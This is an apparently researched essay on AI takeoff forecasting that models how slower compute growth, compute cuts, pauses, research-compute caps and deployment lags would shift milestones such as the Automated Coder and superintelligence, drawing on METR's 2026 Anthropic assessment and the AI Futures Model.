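Between 2019 and 2025, time horizon and compute both grew at roughly constant rates. In this model, that requires γ to have been constant too. If it stays constant, the growth rate of time horizon will remain proportional to that of compute (both in OOMs per year). Halving compute growth would then lengthen a doubling time of seven months to 14, and the milder slowdown from threefold to twofold growth would lengthen it to 11.

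Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at about 0.45, and an earlier estimate of λ/β for OpenAI is about 0.95. Together, these imply that time horizon grows about 0.9 times as fast as compute. This is reasonably consistent with OpenAI's data for 2018 to 2025, in which the two grew at nearly the same rate.

### The test on Llama and Qwen models

If γ is constant, a log-log graph of time horizon against training compute should be a straight line for models built with the same methods, and its slope should be the same across model families. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which both come in several sizes. For Llama, they measured time horizon on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. They inferred the other horizons from benchmark scores.

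With a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, a single slope explained 91% of the remaining variation in 30 data points. The lines flattened somewhat at the top, possibly because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the largest models had too little data for their size. Correcting for this raised the share explained to 95%.

The result covers about four orders of magnitude of training compute but only two families of models, and Whitfill and colleagues don't consider it decisive. Some flattening also remained after the correction. When they allowed the fitted line to curve, the fit improved to 97%, and γ fell as compute rose. This strongly affects the forecast because later horizons then need disproportionately more compute.

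The same method estimates software progress as the part of time-horizon growth that compute can't explain. It comes to about 3.5-fold a year, close to other estimates, but the 95% interval runs from about 2- to 37-fold.

### How late the milestones arrive

For future compute, Whitfill and colleagues took OpenAI's own spending projections up to 2030, which the press had reported in September 2025. They assumed that computation would keep getting cheaper at the past rate. OpenAI's compute then grows at about its historical pace until around 2028 and more slowly afterwards. Compared with a simple extrapolation of the time-horizon trend, the milestones slip as follows:

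| Length of task | Success rate | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| One week of work | 50% | 2 years |
| One month of work | 50% | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month of work | 80% | 7 years |

AI reaches any given horizon at 50% reliability before it reaches the same horizon at 80%. A larger share of the progress toward the 80% milestone therefore happens after the years of fast compute growth.

The second milestone, a month of work, is about four times as long as the first, a week. That is two doublings, so on the old trend the gap between them lasts a little over a year. Delaying the first by two years and the second by four widens the gap to more than three years. The slowdown in this scenario must be much sharper than a drop from threefold to twofold growth, which would delay a milestone due in a year by only seven months.

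Whitfill and colleagues tested how much their assumptions matter. When they added human researchers to the growth law and let staff numbers keep rising 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cut the growth of time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. If hiring slowed along with compute, the cut would return to about 50%. Letting γ fall as compute rises had a far greater effect, increasing the delay to the one-week milestone from two years to seven. If returns to compute are diminishing, the delay in the main forecast is therefore a lower limit.

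The model's most important assumption is that AI labour has no effect on software progress. A million automated researchers would not speed it up unless they came with more chips for experiments, which rules out a software intelligence explosion. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this and offer the forecast only for the period before any such explosion.

### Time horizons since the forecast

Time horizons have since grown faster than the long-run trend. When METR (2026) revised its tasks in January, it again found a doubling time of 196 days for the period since 2019. For the period after 2023, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's current estimate as about 129 days, with a 95% interval from 104 to 158.

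Even forecasters who expected rapid progress were too cautious. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, calculated that the long-run trend implied a 50% time horizon of somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. In January, Cotra guessed it would be 24 hours by then. By early March, METR had already estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a wide 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Anthropic released that model only two and a half months after one with a horizon of about five hours.

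Metavert puts the latest task lengths at 16 hours or more for 50% reliability and 3 to 4 hours for 80%. METR added the first result of 16 hours or more in May 2026. Counting from then, AI would reach one month of work at 50% reliability in mid-2027 at the recent pace, or early 2028 at the long-run pace. It would reach one month at 80% reliability in 2028 or 2029. These dates are before the slowdown in OpenAI's projection or soon after it, so most of the delays that Whitfill and colleagues calculated would disappear.

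This calculation depends more on the doubling time than on the exact horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty in how long people take to complete each task. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. A systematic error in the human times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but that equals only about five months of growth at the recent pace.

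Measurement is a bigger problem for long tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that results above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured human completion times. On tasks that long, reviewers rejected at least 16% of apparent successes as illegitimate. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also report that capabilities relevant to AI R&D are getting harder to measure.

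Equal multiples of time horizon may also not be equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AIs from their results on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. If so, γ can't have been exactly constant, and part of the past trend came from an unusually easy stretch. Outside that stretch, difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of task length, which gives more support for extrapolating from today's horizons.

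The faster trend is harder to explain by compute alone. If time horizon doubles every 129 days, it grows about sevenfold a year, compared with 3.6-fold at the long-run pace. If time horizon grows about as fast as compute, compute growth should also have sped up to about sevenfold a year. But OpenAI's data-centre capacity in gigawatts only about tripled in each of 2024 and 2025, and Epoch AI estimates that the company's computing power roughly quadrupled.

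In December 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo suggested that the extra speed came from reinforcement learning, which companies began to scale up rapidly in 2024. Progress on other benchmarks sped up at the same time, so the cause probably wasn't specific to time horizons. He expected progress to slow again once reinforcement learning took up most of training compute and could no longer grow faster than the total. If he is right, the faster trend was a temporary effect of how companies used their compute, and the long-run relationship could still hold.

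AI labour is another explanation. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that extra labour, mostly from AI, had already roughly doubled the pace of progress by November 2026, while compute growth had not sped up. That would contradict the assumption that research depends on experiment compute alone. Davidson considers this strong evidence only against bottlenecks that would already have appeared. A shortage of experiments could still limit progress later, especially if the value of many new methods can be seen only in larger training runs.

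### When software progress carries takeoff

Once AI supplies the research labour, the effect of slower compute growth depends on the returns to research, *r*. Suppose AI does all the research and has to raise effective compute 10,000-fold to reach the next milestone. Software efficiency is doubling every 4.5 months at the start, λ is 0.6, and experiments don't hold anything up. The growth law then gives these times:

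| *r* | Compute triples every year | Compute doubles every year | Compute stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.1 years | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 1.2 | 1.6 years | 1.9 years | 3.3 years |
| 0.8 | 2.4 years | 3.2 years | 11 years |
| 0.5 | 3.8 years | 5.5 years | over 200 years |

If *r* is 2, slower compute growth adds only about two months, because each software improvement increases the AI workforce enough to bring the next one sooner, and new chips contribute a small part of the gain. If *r* is 0.5, the slowdown adds 1.7 years, or 45%, which is not far from the 59% it would add if progress were strictly proportional to compute growth.

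The last column shows how takeoff stalls when *r* is below 1. The initial burst of progress fades, and further progress depends on getting more chips. With flat compute, the first tenfold gain in software takes about a year and a half when *r* is 0.8, compared with 1.1 years when it is 1.2, so an observer could at first mistake a stalled takeoff for the start of an explosion.

Compute growth would matter more in every row if experiments were scarce. The AI Futures Model includes this scarcity, and its median case from December 2025 fell just short of a taste-only singularity. The typical simulation was therefore close to the region where a slowdown in the 2030s has a large effect. The slowdown would matter much less in the simulations that had such a singularity.

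Davidson's view of the feedback loop changed only moderately in November 2026. More capable AI evidently provides far more research labour than Davidson had thought, but it is less clear how much that labour can achieve without more compute. Davidson still thinks the loop could either accelerate or fade, but expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast even if it fades.

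### Where five years of delay came from

When the AI Futures Project replaced its *AI 2027* timelines model in December 2025, the date of the Superhuman Coder (SC) moved from January 2027 to December 2031 with Lifland's median settings. The group attributed the five years to four changes:

| Change | Added delay |
|---|---|
| AI helps less with research before SC arrives | 2 years |
| Compute and human staff grow more slowly | 1 year |
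| Software progress needs experiment compute as well as labour | 1 year |
| Other settings, mostly for the growth of time horizon | 1 year |

The first change corrects two problems in the older model. If AI doubled the speed of software research, the model had software improving twice as fast forever, even though improvements are supposed to get harder to find. The forecasters hadn't noticed they were assuming this. The model also overestimated how much AI would speed up research before reaching SC, partly because of a programming error. If SC made research five times as fast, an AI halfway to SC was meant to make it 2.2 times as fast, which is half the speed-up on a logarithmic scale.

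Slower inputs and experiment compute together account for two of the five years. The exact split probably depends on the order of the changes. A slowdown around 2030 can hardly affect a milestone that arrives in January 2027. It starts to matter once weaker automation has pushed the milestone into the slower years. Weaker automation also means that more of the progress must come from compute and human researchers.

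The comparison also depends on the version of the old model. If time horizon grows exponentially and later doublings don't get easier, the old model puts SC in September 2028, and the delay is only a little over three years.

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, separated the effect of slower inputs more directly. The *AI 2027* scenario has takeoff, from full coding automation to superintelligence, happening over the course of 2027. By early 2026 the measurable predictions were coming true at about 65% of the expected pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo first stretched the scenario to fit, and then used the AI Futures Model to allow for slower growth in training compute and human labour:

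| Assumption | Takeoff begins | Superintelligence | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scenario | Start of 2027 | End of 2027 | 1 year |
| 65% of the pace throughout | Late 2027 | Mid-2029 | about 1½ years |
| 65% of the pace, with inputs slowing | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | 2 years |

Slower input growth delayed the end of takeoff more than the start, making takeoff about half a year longer. The 65% figure is now out of date because further results by July 2026 suggested a pace closer to 75%. That faster pace would bring both dates forward and leave less time for slower input growth to have an effect.

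### Does a late takeoff have to be slow?

In the AI Futures Model, simulations that reach AC early also tend to have a fast takeoff. Lifland tested two ways of delaying AC, and the results suggested that slowing compute growth is part of the reason. But the link would exist to some extent even if compute grew at a constant rate, because in some simulations AI is unusually useful to researchers, which both brings AC sooner and speeds up takeoff.

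Kokotajlo doubts the link because he expects companies to have piled up compute before a late takeoff. He also expects the first methods that reach the milestones to use compute inefficiently, which would leave a lot of room for quick improvement.

The two views concern different quantities. When growth slows, compute rises by a smaller percentage each year, but the total still grows. If compute doubles every year from 2030 to 2035, a company ends up with 32 times as much. In the growth law with λ at 0.6, that makes research effort eight times as large.

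Whether the extra effort speeds up progress depends on how much software has improved in the meantime. If software efficiency also rose 32-fold and β is 0.6, further improvements are eight times as hard to find. This cancels out the extra effort, so software progresses no faster in 2035 than in 2030, despite the company's larger stock of chips. This is the usual situation in the AI Futures Model, where a late AC normally means that the same kind of progress took longer than expected.

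Suppose instead that AC is late because current methods lack something important, such as the ability to keep learning on the job, and that someone discovers a new method in 2035 that provides it. Nobody will have spent five years refining that method, so the easy improvements will still be available. Eight times the research effort could then produce progress up to eight times as fast, at least at first. Some of the older refinements would probably carry over to the new method, which would reduce this speedup.

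A late takeoff should be slow if AI simply had further to go, but it could be very fast if progress was held up by a missing idea. A forecaster who sees only that AC is late can't tell which is true. The AI Futures Model mostly assumes the first explanation because it can't represent a discovery that suddenly makes a large stock of chips more useful.

### Twenty years of waiting for compute

*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* describes a takeoff that is very slow at first and then very fast. RSI (recursive self-improvement) here means that AI can do the routine work of building its own successor. The twenty years in the title run from that point to the invention of a superintelligence that could set off a software intelligence explosion.

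In this scenario AI thinks quickly but learns slowly. To acquire a really new skill, it has to create training tasks and train the next model on them, which takes weeks or months. Most of that time is spent waiting for chips to finish the training, so replacing the human staff hardly speeds it up. Smaller models would train faster, but they wouldn't be capable enough to run the process. Faster chips for running AI don't help much either, since training still needs the same number of operations.

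The number of chips therefore sets the pace, just as it stops growing quickly. The essay expects a marked slowdown from about 2032, when companies start retiring old chips almost as fast as they can add new ones. A shortage of the machines that print chips limits new production. If AI has invented no better way to learn by then, the next large increase in compute has to come from factories that robots build and run:

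| Stage | Duration | Ends in |
|---|---|---|
| AI can build its own successors | | 2028–2032 |
| AI makes robots useful for most work | 2–3 years | 2030–2034 |
| Existing factories switch to making robots | 3–5 years | 2034–2039 |
| Robot-run industry doubles every year, growing 1,000-fold | about 10 years | 2044–2050 |

If speed rose in proportion to compute, AI with 1,000 times the compute could build each successor 1,000 times as fast and get through centuries of research in months. The speedup may be smaller, because a training run can't always finish 1,000 times sooner on 1,000 times the chips. But the argument depends only on AI having done an enormous amount of research by 2050.

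The essay's author means the twenty years as an upper limit and calls the slow path only "not too unlikely". The author gives a 50% chance that takeoff happens by 2032, before the compute slowdown, and thinks the missing inventions could come at any time.

Several readers found even that too pessimistic. One said that a decade or more without an important new idea would be the longest such period in computing since before the vacuum tube. The author pointed out that the Transformer had taken more than 60 years to invent. The reader replied that earlier computers were too slow to run one. That reply partly supports the essay's conclusion, because if new ideas become useful only when there is enough compute to try them, a slowdown in compute delays the ideas too.

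Investors might pay for robot factories well before robots are profitable, as they did with data centres, which would shorten the middle stages. The author thinks investment on the necessary scale will come only after robots have proved profitable, because spending on AI data centres took several years after ChatGPT to approach a trillion dollars a year. The yearly doubling of robot-run industry is a guess, and if each doubling took two years, the last stage would last 20 years instead of ten.

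The essay's starting date matters most. If Lifland and colleagues are right that a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, AI will have several years to work on better ways to learn while compute is still growing quickly. The slowdown would then affect only takeoffs that had not reached superintelligence by the early 2030s.

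## What a sudden cut in compute does during takeoff

A sudden cut takes away compute that AI researchers are already using, whereas under slower growth, AI companies' compute still increases every year. A cut could come from a law, an agreement between companies or a company's own decision. Forecasters have started to model such cuts because several proposals for slowing AI development depend on them.

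Suppose a company has 100 units of research compute and has been tripling it every year. If growth slows to doubling each year, the company will have 200 units next year. If growth stops, it will still have 100. If its compute is cut tenfold, it will have 10, and getting back to 100 will take about 2.1 years if tripling resumes.

### When growth stops

The AI Futures Project tried stopping all growth in training and experiment compute, using earlier settings of Kokotajlo's that put the Automated Coder (AC) in 2030:

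| Compute stops growing | AC arrives | AC to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.3 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | 4 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | well over 5 years |

With the earliest stop, AC takes about four times as long to arrive. About half of the growth in effective compute comes from training compute, and that half stops immediately. The other half comes from software, which keeps improving but more slowly, because experiment compute accounts for roughly 70% of the growth in research effort. Software growth gradually falls towards 30% of what it would have been, and averages about 50% over the first 12 years. Effective compute therefore grows at about a quarter of its original pace over that period.

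The effect is gradual because a company that stops adding chips keeps the ones it has, so stopping in 2029 delays AC by only about a year. Takeoff still takes three times as long, because it comes later, when the company lacks several years of compute it would otherwise have added.

### Old training runs don't gain from new software

A cut is harder to model than a stop. The usual formula for effective compute, *E = S × C*, multiplies software efficiency by all the training compute the company has spent so far. This works well enough while growth is smooth, but a cut reduces the compute the company can spend from now on, and the formula has no term for that.

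Dividing *C* by ten to represent the cut would exaggerate the slowdown. Effective compute would fall tenfold overnight, as if the company had lost its best model and had to retrain it on a smaller budget. In fact, the company keeps the model and can go on improving it and using it for research. Keeping *C* at its current value and slowing its growth would understate the slowdown, because each new algorithm would count as improving every training run the company had ever done, including those that finished years before anyone discovered the algorithm.

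The solution is to apply software efficiency to training compute only when the company spends it:

*dE/dt = T × S*

Here *T* is the rate of training in operations per year, though it stood for research taste in the earlier equations. A better algorithm makes all later training more valuable, but not past training, so a company with a tenth of the compute benefits from its discoveries at a tenth of the rate.

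For example, suppose training compute is flat and software efficiency grows tenfold a year. A tenfold cut then reduces software growth to 2.5-fold a year. Starting from an effective compute of 1, the methods give:

| | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cut | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Cut, with *C* divided by ten | 0.25 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Cut, with *C* left alone | 2.5 | 6.3 | 16 |
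| Cut, with *dE/dt = T × S* | 1.4 | 2.3 | 4.7 |

In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added a retraining step to its model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. According to the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the change also let the forecasters estimate the effect of policies that reduce the compute available for AI development.

The equation treats all training as one continuous run, but companies sometimes restart training, for instance to use a new architecture, and then have to build up effective compute from zero again. This takes much longer on a reduced budget, so a real cut would probably slow progress somewhat more than the equation implies.

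### How much a cut slows takeoff

Suppose a company's compute for training, experiments and AI workers falls by a factor of *k* and then stays flat. At any given level of capability, its research effort is now lower by a factor of ρ. The slowdown *N* is the time the company takes to get from one milestone to the next, divided by the time it would have taken if its compute had stayed flat at the old level.

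Dividing the training equation by *E* gives the growth rate:

*growth rate of E = T × S / E*

Just after the cut, *T* is *k* times lower while *S* and *E* are unchanged, so progress slows by a factor of *k*. The rate of progress then partly recovers, because software keeps improving while effective compute hardly grows. The recovery ends when effective compute is growing as fast as software efficiency.

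Now compare the two companies when each reaches the same *E*. The company with less compute must have better software to have got there, and the growth-rate equation shows how much better:

*S after the cut / S without the cut = k / N*

Better software is also harder to improve. In the growth law, software efficiency grows at the rate *R / S^β*, so the cut slows software growth by ρ through lower research effort and by *(k/N)^β* through greater difficulty:

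*N = ρ × (k/N)^β*

Solving for *N* gives

*N = (ρ × k^β)^(1/(1+β))*

With a tenfold cut, ρ = 2.5 and β = 1, *N* is 5. To reach each milestone, the company needs software twice as efficient as it would have needed without the cut. Further improvements are then twice as hard to find, and research effort is 2.5 times lower, so progress is five times slower.

The formula also behaves sensibly at the extremes. If β is 0, improvements never get harder to find, so better software eventually makes up for the lost training and *N* equals ρ. If β is very large, software can barely improve any further, and *N* approaches *k*. For a tenfold cut:

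| β | ρ = 2.5 | ρ = 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.4 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 5.0 | 6.7 |
| 3 | 7.1 | 8.2 |
| Very large | 10 | 10 |

The first value of ρ comes from the AI Futures Project's interviews and surveys about present-day research. The model's throughput formula gives the second value once coding labour is unlimited and experiments are the main constraint.

When the AI Futures Project added the training equation to its model and sampled from its parameter ranges, a tenfold cut in compute made takeoff about six times slower in the median case, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8 times. With the parameters at their medians, takeoff was between 5.2 and about 6 times slower, regardless of when during takeoff the cut came. The table gives a slowdown of 5.4 times with unlimited coding labour when β is 0.3, which is about its December median. For a cut two years before AC, the median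 slowdown is about 5 times, probably because research depends less on experiment compute while coding labour is still scarce.

Most of the spread comes from uncertainty about how fast software is improving now. If the same research effort has produced faster software progress, improvements must be easier to find, so β is lower and a cut has less effect. If research effort has been growing 1.9-fold a year, threefold annual software growth implies a β of about 0.6, and tenfold growth implies about 0.3. The other main source of uncertainty is how much research depends on experiment compute.

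### Cuts while compute keeps growing

The sixfold slowdown applies to companies whose compute has stopped growing. If total compute keeps growing after a cut, companies can make up the lost progress much more easily.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, gives a formula for this case. It uses Gan's 18-month scenario for getting from AC to Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI), in which compute doubles every six months and research has an elasticity of one half. If the company devotes a constant share of its compute to research, the length of takeoff in months satisfies

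*2^(months/12) = 1 + √(50% / research share) × (2^1.5 − 1)*

The last column below uses the same equation but freezes compute at its level when AC arrives:

| Research share | Takeoff if compute keeps growing | Takeoff if compute is frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18 months | 32 months |
| 25% | 22 months | 45 months |
| 15% | 25 months | 58 months |
| 5% | 33 months | 100 months |

A tenfold cut makes takeoff about 3.2 times as long with frozen compute, but less than doubles its length with growing compute. Very long delays therefore require extreme cuts if growth continues. Gan calculates that a common rule chosen in the companies' joint interest would stretch takeoff to 69 months. By the formula, that corresponds to a research share of about 0.06%.

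Even with frozen compute, Gan's slowdown is about half the AI Futures Model's. Gan's equation turns research compute directly into capability, so a tenfold cut slows progress by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. It has no separate training run, so a shortage of training compute can't hold back the use of new methods. If an elasticity of one half applies only to research effort, the slowdown formula gives a factor of 4.1 when β is 0.3 and 5.6 when β is 1.

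Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a similar number in a different way. There, software progress is proportional to

*labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45*

where R&D compute means experiment compute. A tenfold cut in this compute alone slows software progress 2.8-fold. But if AI does nearly all the research and runs on chips subject to the same cut, labour falls tenfold too. The exponents add up to 1, so software progress becomes ten times slower. Two forecasters who both use "an elasticity of about one half" can therefore disagree greatly about what a cut would do.

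Gan uses the same value, one half, in several related papers, but assumes it for illustration rather than estimating it. Its repeated use is therefore not evidence that it is correct.

### Pauses

Gan's equation also shows what happens when a company stops research on stronger models while its stock of chips continues to grow. If it pauses for a year when AC arrives, it has four times as much compute when it resumes, and its research is twice as fast. It then reaches TED-AI in about 11 months instead of 18. The pause delays the first milestones after AC by a year, but it delays TED-AI by only about five months. A two-year pause shortens the remaining takeoff to six and a half months and delays TED-AI by about a year.

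A pause that lets chips accumulate makes the takeoff afterwards faster. The accumulated chips also make an international pause harder to maintain. In the model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a country six months behind a halted leader needs 12 months to catch up if it breaks the agreement at the start of the pause, but less than six months if it breaks it after two years. The leader then has less time to notice and respond. A pause that also stopped the growth of compute would avoid this problem, but Gan doesn't model one.

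### A cap on research compute

Larsen and Dean propose limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to research on stronger models. They estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. The cap would be a 4.3-fold cut from the 64% share in their hypothetical disclosure.

The cap covers experiments, data generation, training more capable models, and the AI workers that help with any of these. Larsen and Dean would also count safety research that improves capabilities as a side effect, and work for customers if the company trains on the results. This broad definition fits the slowdown formula, which assumes every part of research shrinks together. If the cap covered only training, the company could use the freed chips for experiments and recover some of the loss through better software.

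If total compute quadruples every year, the delay can't be much more than a year, because the capped company will have as much research compute after about 12 and a half months as it had before the cap. At worst, it could do nothing until then and afterwards follow its original path, which Gan calls a replay. If compute only triples every year, the maximum delay is about 16 months.

Larsen and Dean's rough estimate is thus close to the longest delay such a cap could cause while compute grows fourfold a year. In Gan's scenario, a 4.3-fold cut when AC arrives delays TED-AI by about nine months. A cap has a larger effect when compute grows more slowly, so the same cap could delay takeoff for longer if it were introduced during the slowdown expected around 2030.

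The estimate also depends on companies classifying their compute honestly. If a company at the cap disguised another 6% of its compute as something other than research, its true research share would be 21%, or 40% more than the cap allows. Larsen and Dean think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried hard to cheat.

Requiring more safety research wouldn't necessarily slow takeoff. Gan (2026) points out in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that a company could take the extra compute from its customers, which would leave the dates of capability milestones unchanged. The milestones would be delayed only if the company took compute from research on stronger models.

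### Why a six-week training delay costs only days

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the AI Futures Project's model, this delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

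The figure is so small because research continues during the cut. Suppose software efficiency grows tenfold a year and a company stops all training for six weeks, but its researchers carry on as before. When training resumes, the company is six weeks behind. Six months after the stop began, it is 16 days behind, and after a year it is five days behind. By then it has done much more training with much better software, so the training it missed is a small part of the total.

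Anthropic delayed one pretraining run, so it could keep training existing models in the meantime. But its researchers may have to work with a slightly weaker AI, which this example doesn't account for. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The estimate would also be too low if dangerous capabilities were only weeks away, since the company would have had little time to catch up.

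A cap on research compute also reduces the number of experiments for as long as the cap lasts. A company can make up for missed training later by using better software, but missed experiments delay the discovery of that software. If Anthropic had stopped its experiments and AI workers for the same six weeks, the delay would have been close to six weeks, minus any time its growing stock of chips let it recover.

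### Waiting before AI can help with research

Amodei also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop its successors. Anthropic has committed to a 14-day wait as an experiment. A waiting period doesn't reduce the company's compute, but it lengthens the time between generations of AI researchers.

Lifland estimated the effect on a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) and TED-AI. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's latest takeoff model to estimate the effect on artificial superintelligence (ASI):

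| Waiting period | Delay to SAR | Delay to TED-AI | Delay to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 2 weeks | 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | 126 days for a 60-day wait |

The delays to TED-AI and ASI are longer than a single waiting period because the rule applies again to each new model. They are still short because, as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one. Lifland's figures for the longer wait generously assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A company that could use small improvements immediately would lose less time.

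A much longer lag would have a larger effect. In Gan's scenario, requiring companies to use 21-month-old models for research delays at least one milestone by a year, as does a research share of 7.7%.

Lifland and Dean (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, find that a compute cap slows progress immediately, while a deployment lag works better over the longer term. That makes sense because using an older model slows a company's research only a little while people still do much of the work, but slows it much more once AI does nearly all of it. They slightly prefer caps but would combine the two, and they think the choice is close enough that political feasibility should decide it.

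Any of these measures would do less if only one company adopted it. In Gan's model of competing companies, when one slows to the pace that would be best for all of them together, its rivals slow only part of the way to that pace.

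## How the models compare with progress measured in 2026

Takeoff models predict how much AI will speed up AI research on the way to superintelligence. Until late 2026, forecasters could check those predictions only against surveys, public benchmarks and their own guesses. Then Anthropic let METR examine its internal records. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company is improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. The AI Futures Model calculates how much AI speeds up progress at every date in a simulation, so forecasters can compare its results with METR's estimate without waiting for a milestone.

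### What METR found at Anthropic

METR had access from 12 August to 29 October 2026. It looked at benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR didn't try the unreleased models itself. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for its work, though AI companies give it access to their models.

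The main public evidence is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have gained points on it about twice as fast as before. The size of the acceleration depends on how one analyses the data:

| Estimate | Acceleration |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement | about 2× (1.3–3× plausible) |
| Benchmark trend, including recent internal models | about 1.9× |
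| Range across different analyses of the benchmarks | 1.1–2.9× |
| Benchmark trend with other companies' models included | 1.4× |
| One of Anthropic's own leading indicators, from a private report | 1.97× |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could show a single jump in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after. Such a jump would bring all later milestones forward by the same amount, while a faster trend would bring more distant milestones forward by more. The unreleased internal models matter a lot here because they are evidence for the faster trend.

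METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025.

Outsiders can't check that 80% because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers. The redactions cover METR's reasons for crediting AI and its analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR also says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations. Public evidence gives some support for the twofold pace, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement for the share due to AI, which matters more for takeoff models.

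Anthropic's own estimate was similar. In a document published in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, it put the central estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR considers it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

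### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Doubling the overall pace of progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. Progress comes from both training compute and software, so if compute growth hasn't changed, software has to make up the whole difference:

*software speed-up = 1 + (overall speed-up − 1) / software's usual share of progress*

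If software normally provides half of all progress, it must improve three times as fast to double the overall pace. If it provides two-thirds, 2.5 times is enough. Improving software takes compute for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally and experiment compute stays on trend, labour has to rise by the square of the software speed-up, so a threefold speed-up requires nine times the labour.

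Faster progress also uses up the easy improvements sooner. Hiring continues at about the old rate, so AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra's estimates, which allow for some uncertainty about how much of the acceleration is due to AI, are:

| What speeds up | Factor |
|---|---|
| Overall progress | 2× |
| Software progress | 2–3× |
| Research labour, when the acceleration begins | 4–9× |
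| Research labour, after several months of it | about 10× |

A tenfold labour uplift here means that every researcher thinks, reads, codes and talks ten times as fast. This is worth much more than having ten times as many researchers, who would duplicate one another's work. Ryan Greenblatt calls this kind of speedup "serial labor acceleration". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a fourfold acceleration would be as useful to Anthropic as its technical staff getting four hours of work done every hour without AI. Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached even a fourfold acceleration with Mythos Preview.

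In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees were reporting a 12-fold uplift by October. That is close to Cotra's estimate, but METR treats the polls as very loose evidence. Other measures are lower. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Under several standard economic models, this implies that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' output. But the calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

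In its May survey, METR also asked people how AI had changed the value of their work over time. Respondents estimated that AI multiplied that value by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to do so by 2.5 in March 2027. They reported a larger gain in speed, but the median was threefold, far below a tenfold uplift. Anthropic's staff may have gained more, since they have better models than the public does.

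### What forecasters expected

Forecasters had already been moving their dates earlier during 2026. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo had moved his median for the Automated Coder (AC) from late 2029 to mid-2028. He shortened his estimate of how long time horizons take to double from 5.5 months to four, because METR's revised horizons were growing faster and newly tested models continued the fast trend. Impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, he also cut the 80% time horizon needed for AC from three years of work to one.

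The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gave these dates for AC in August, assuming that companies go as fast as they technically can:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

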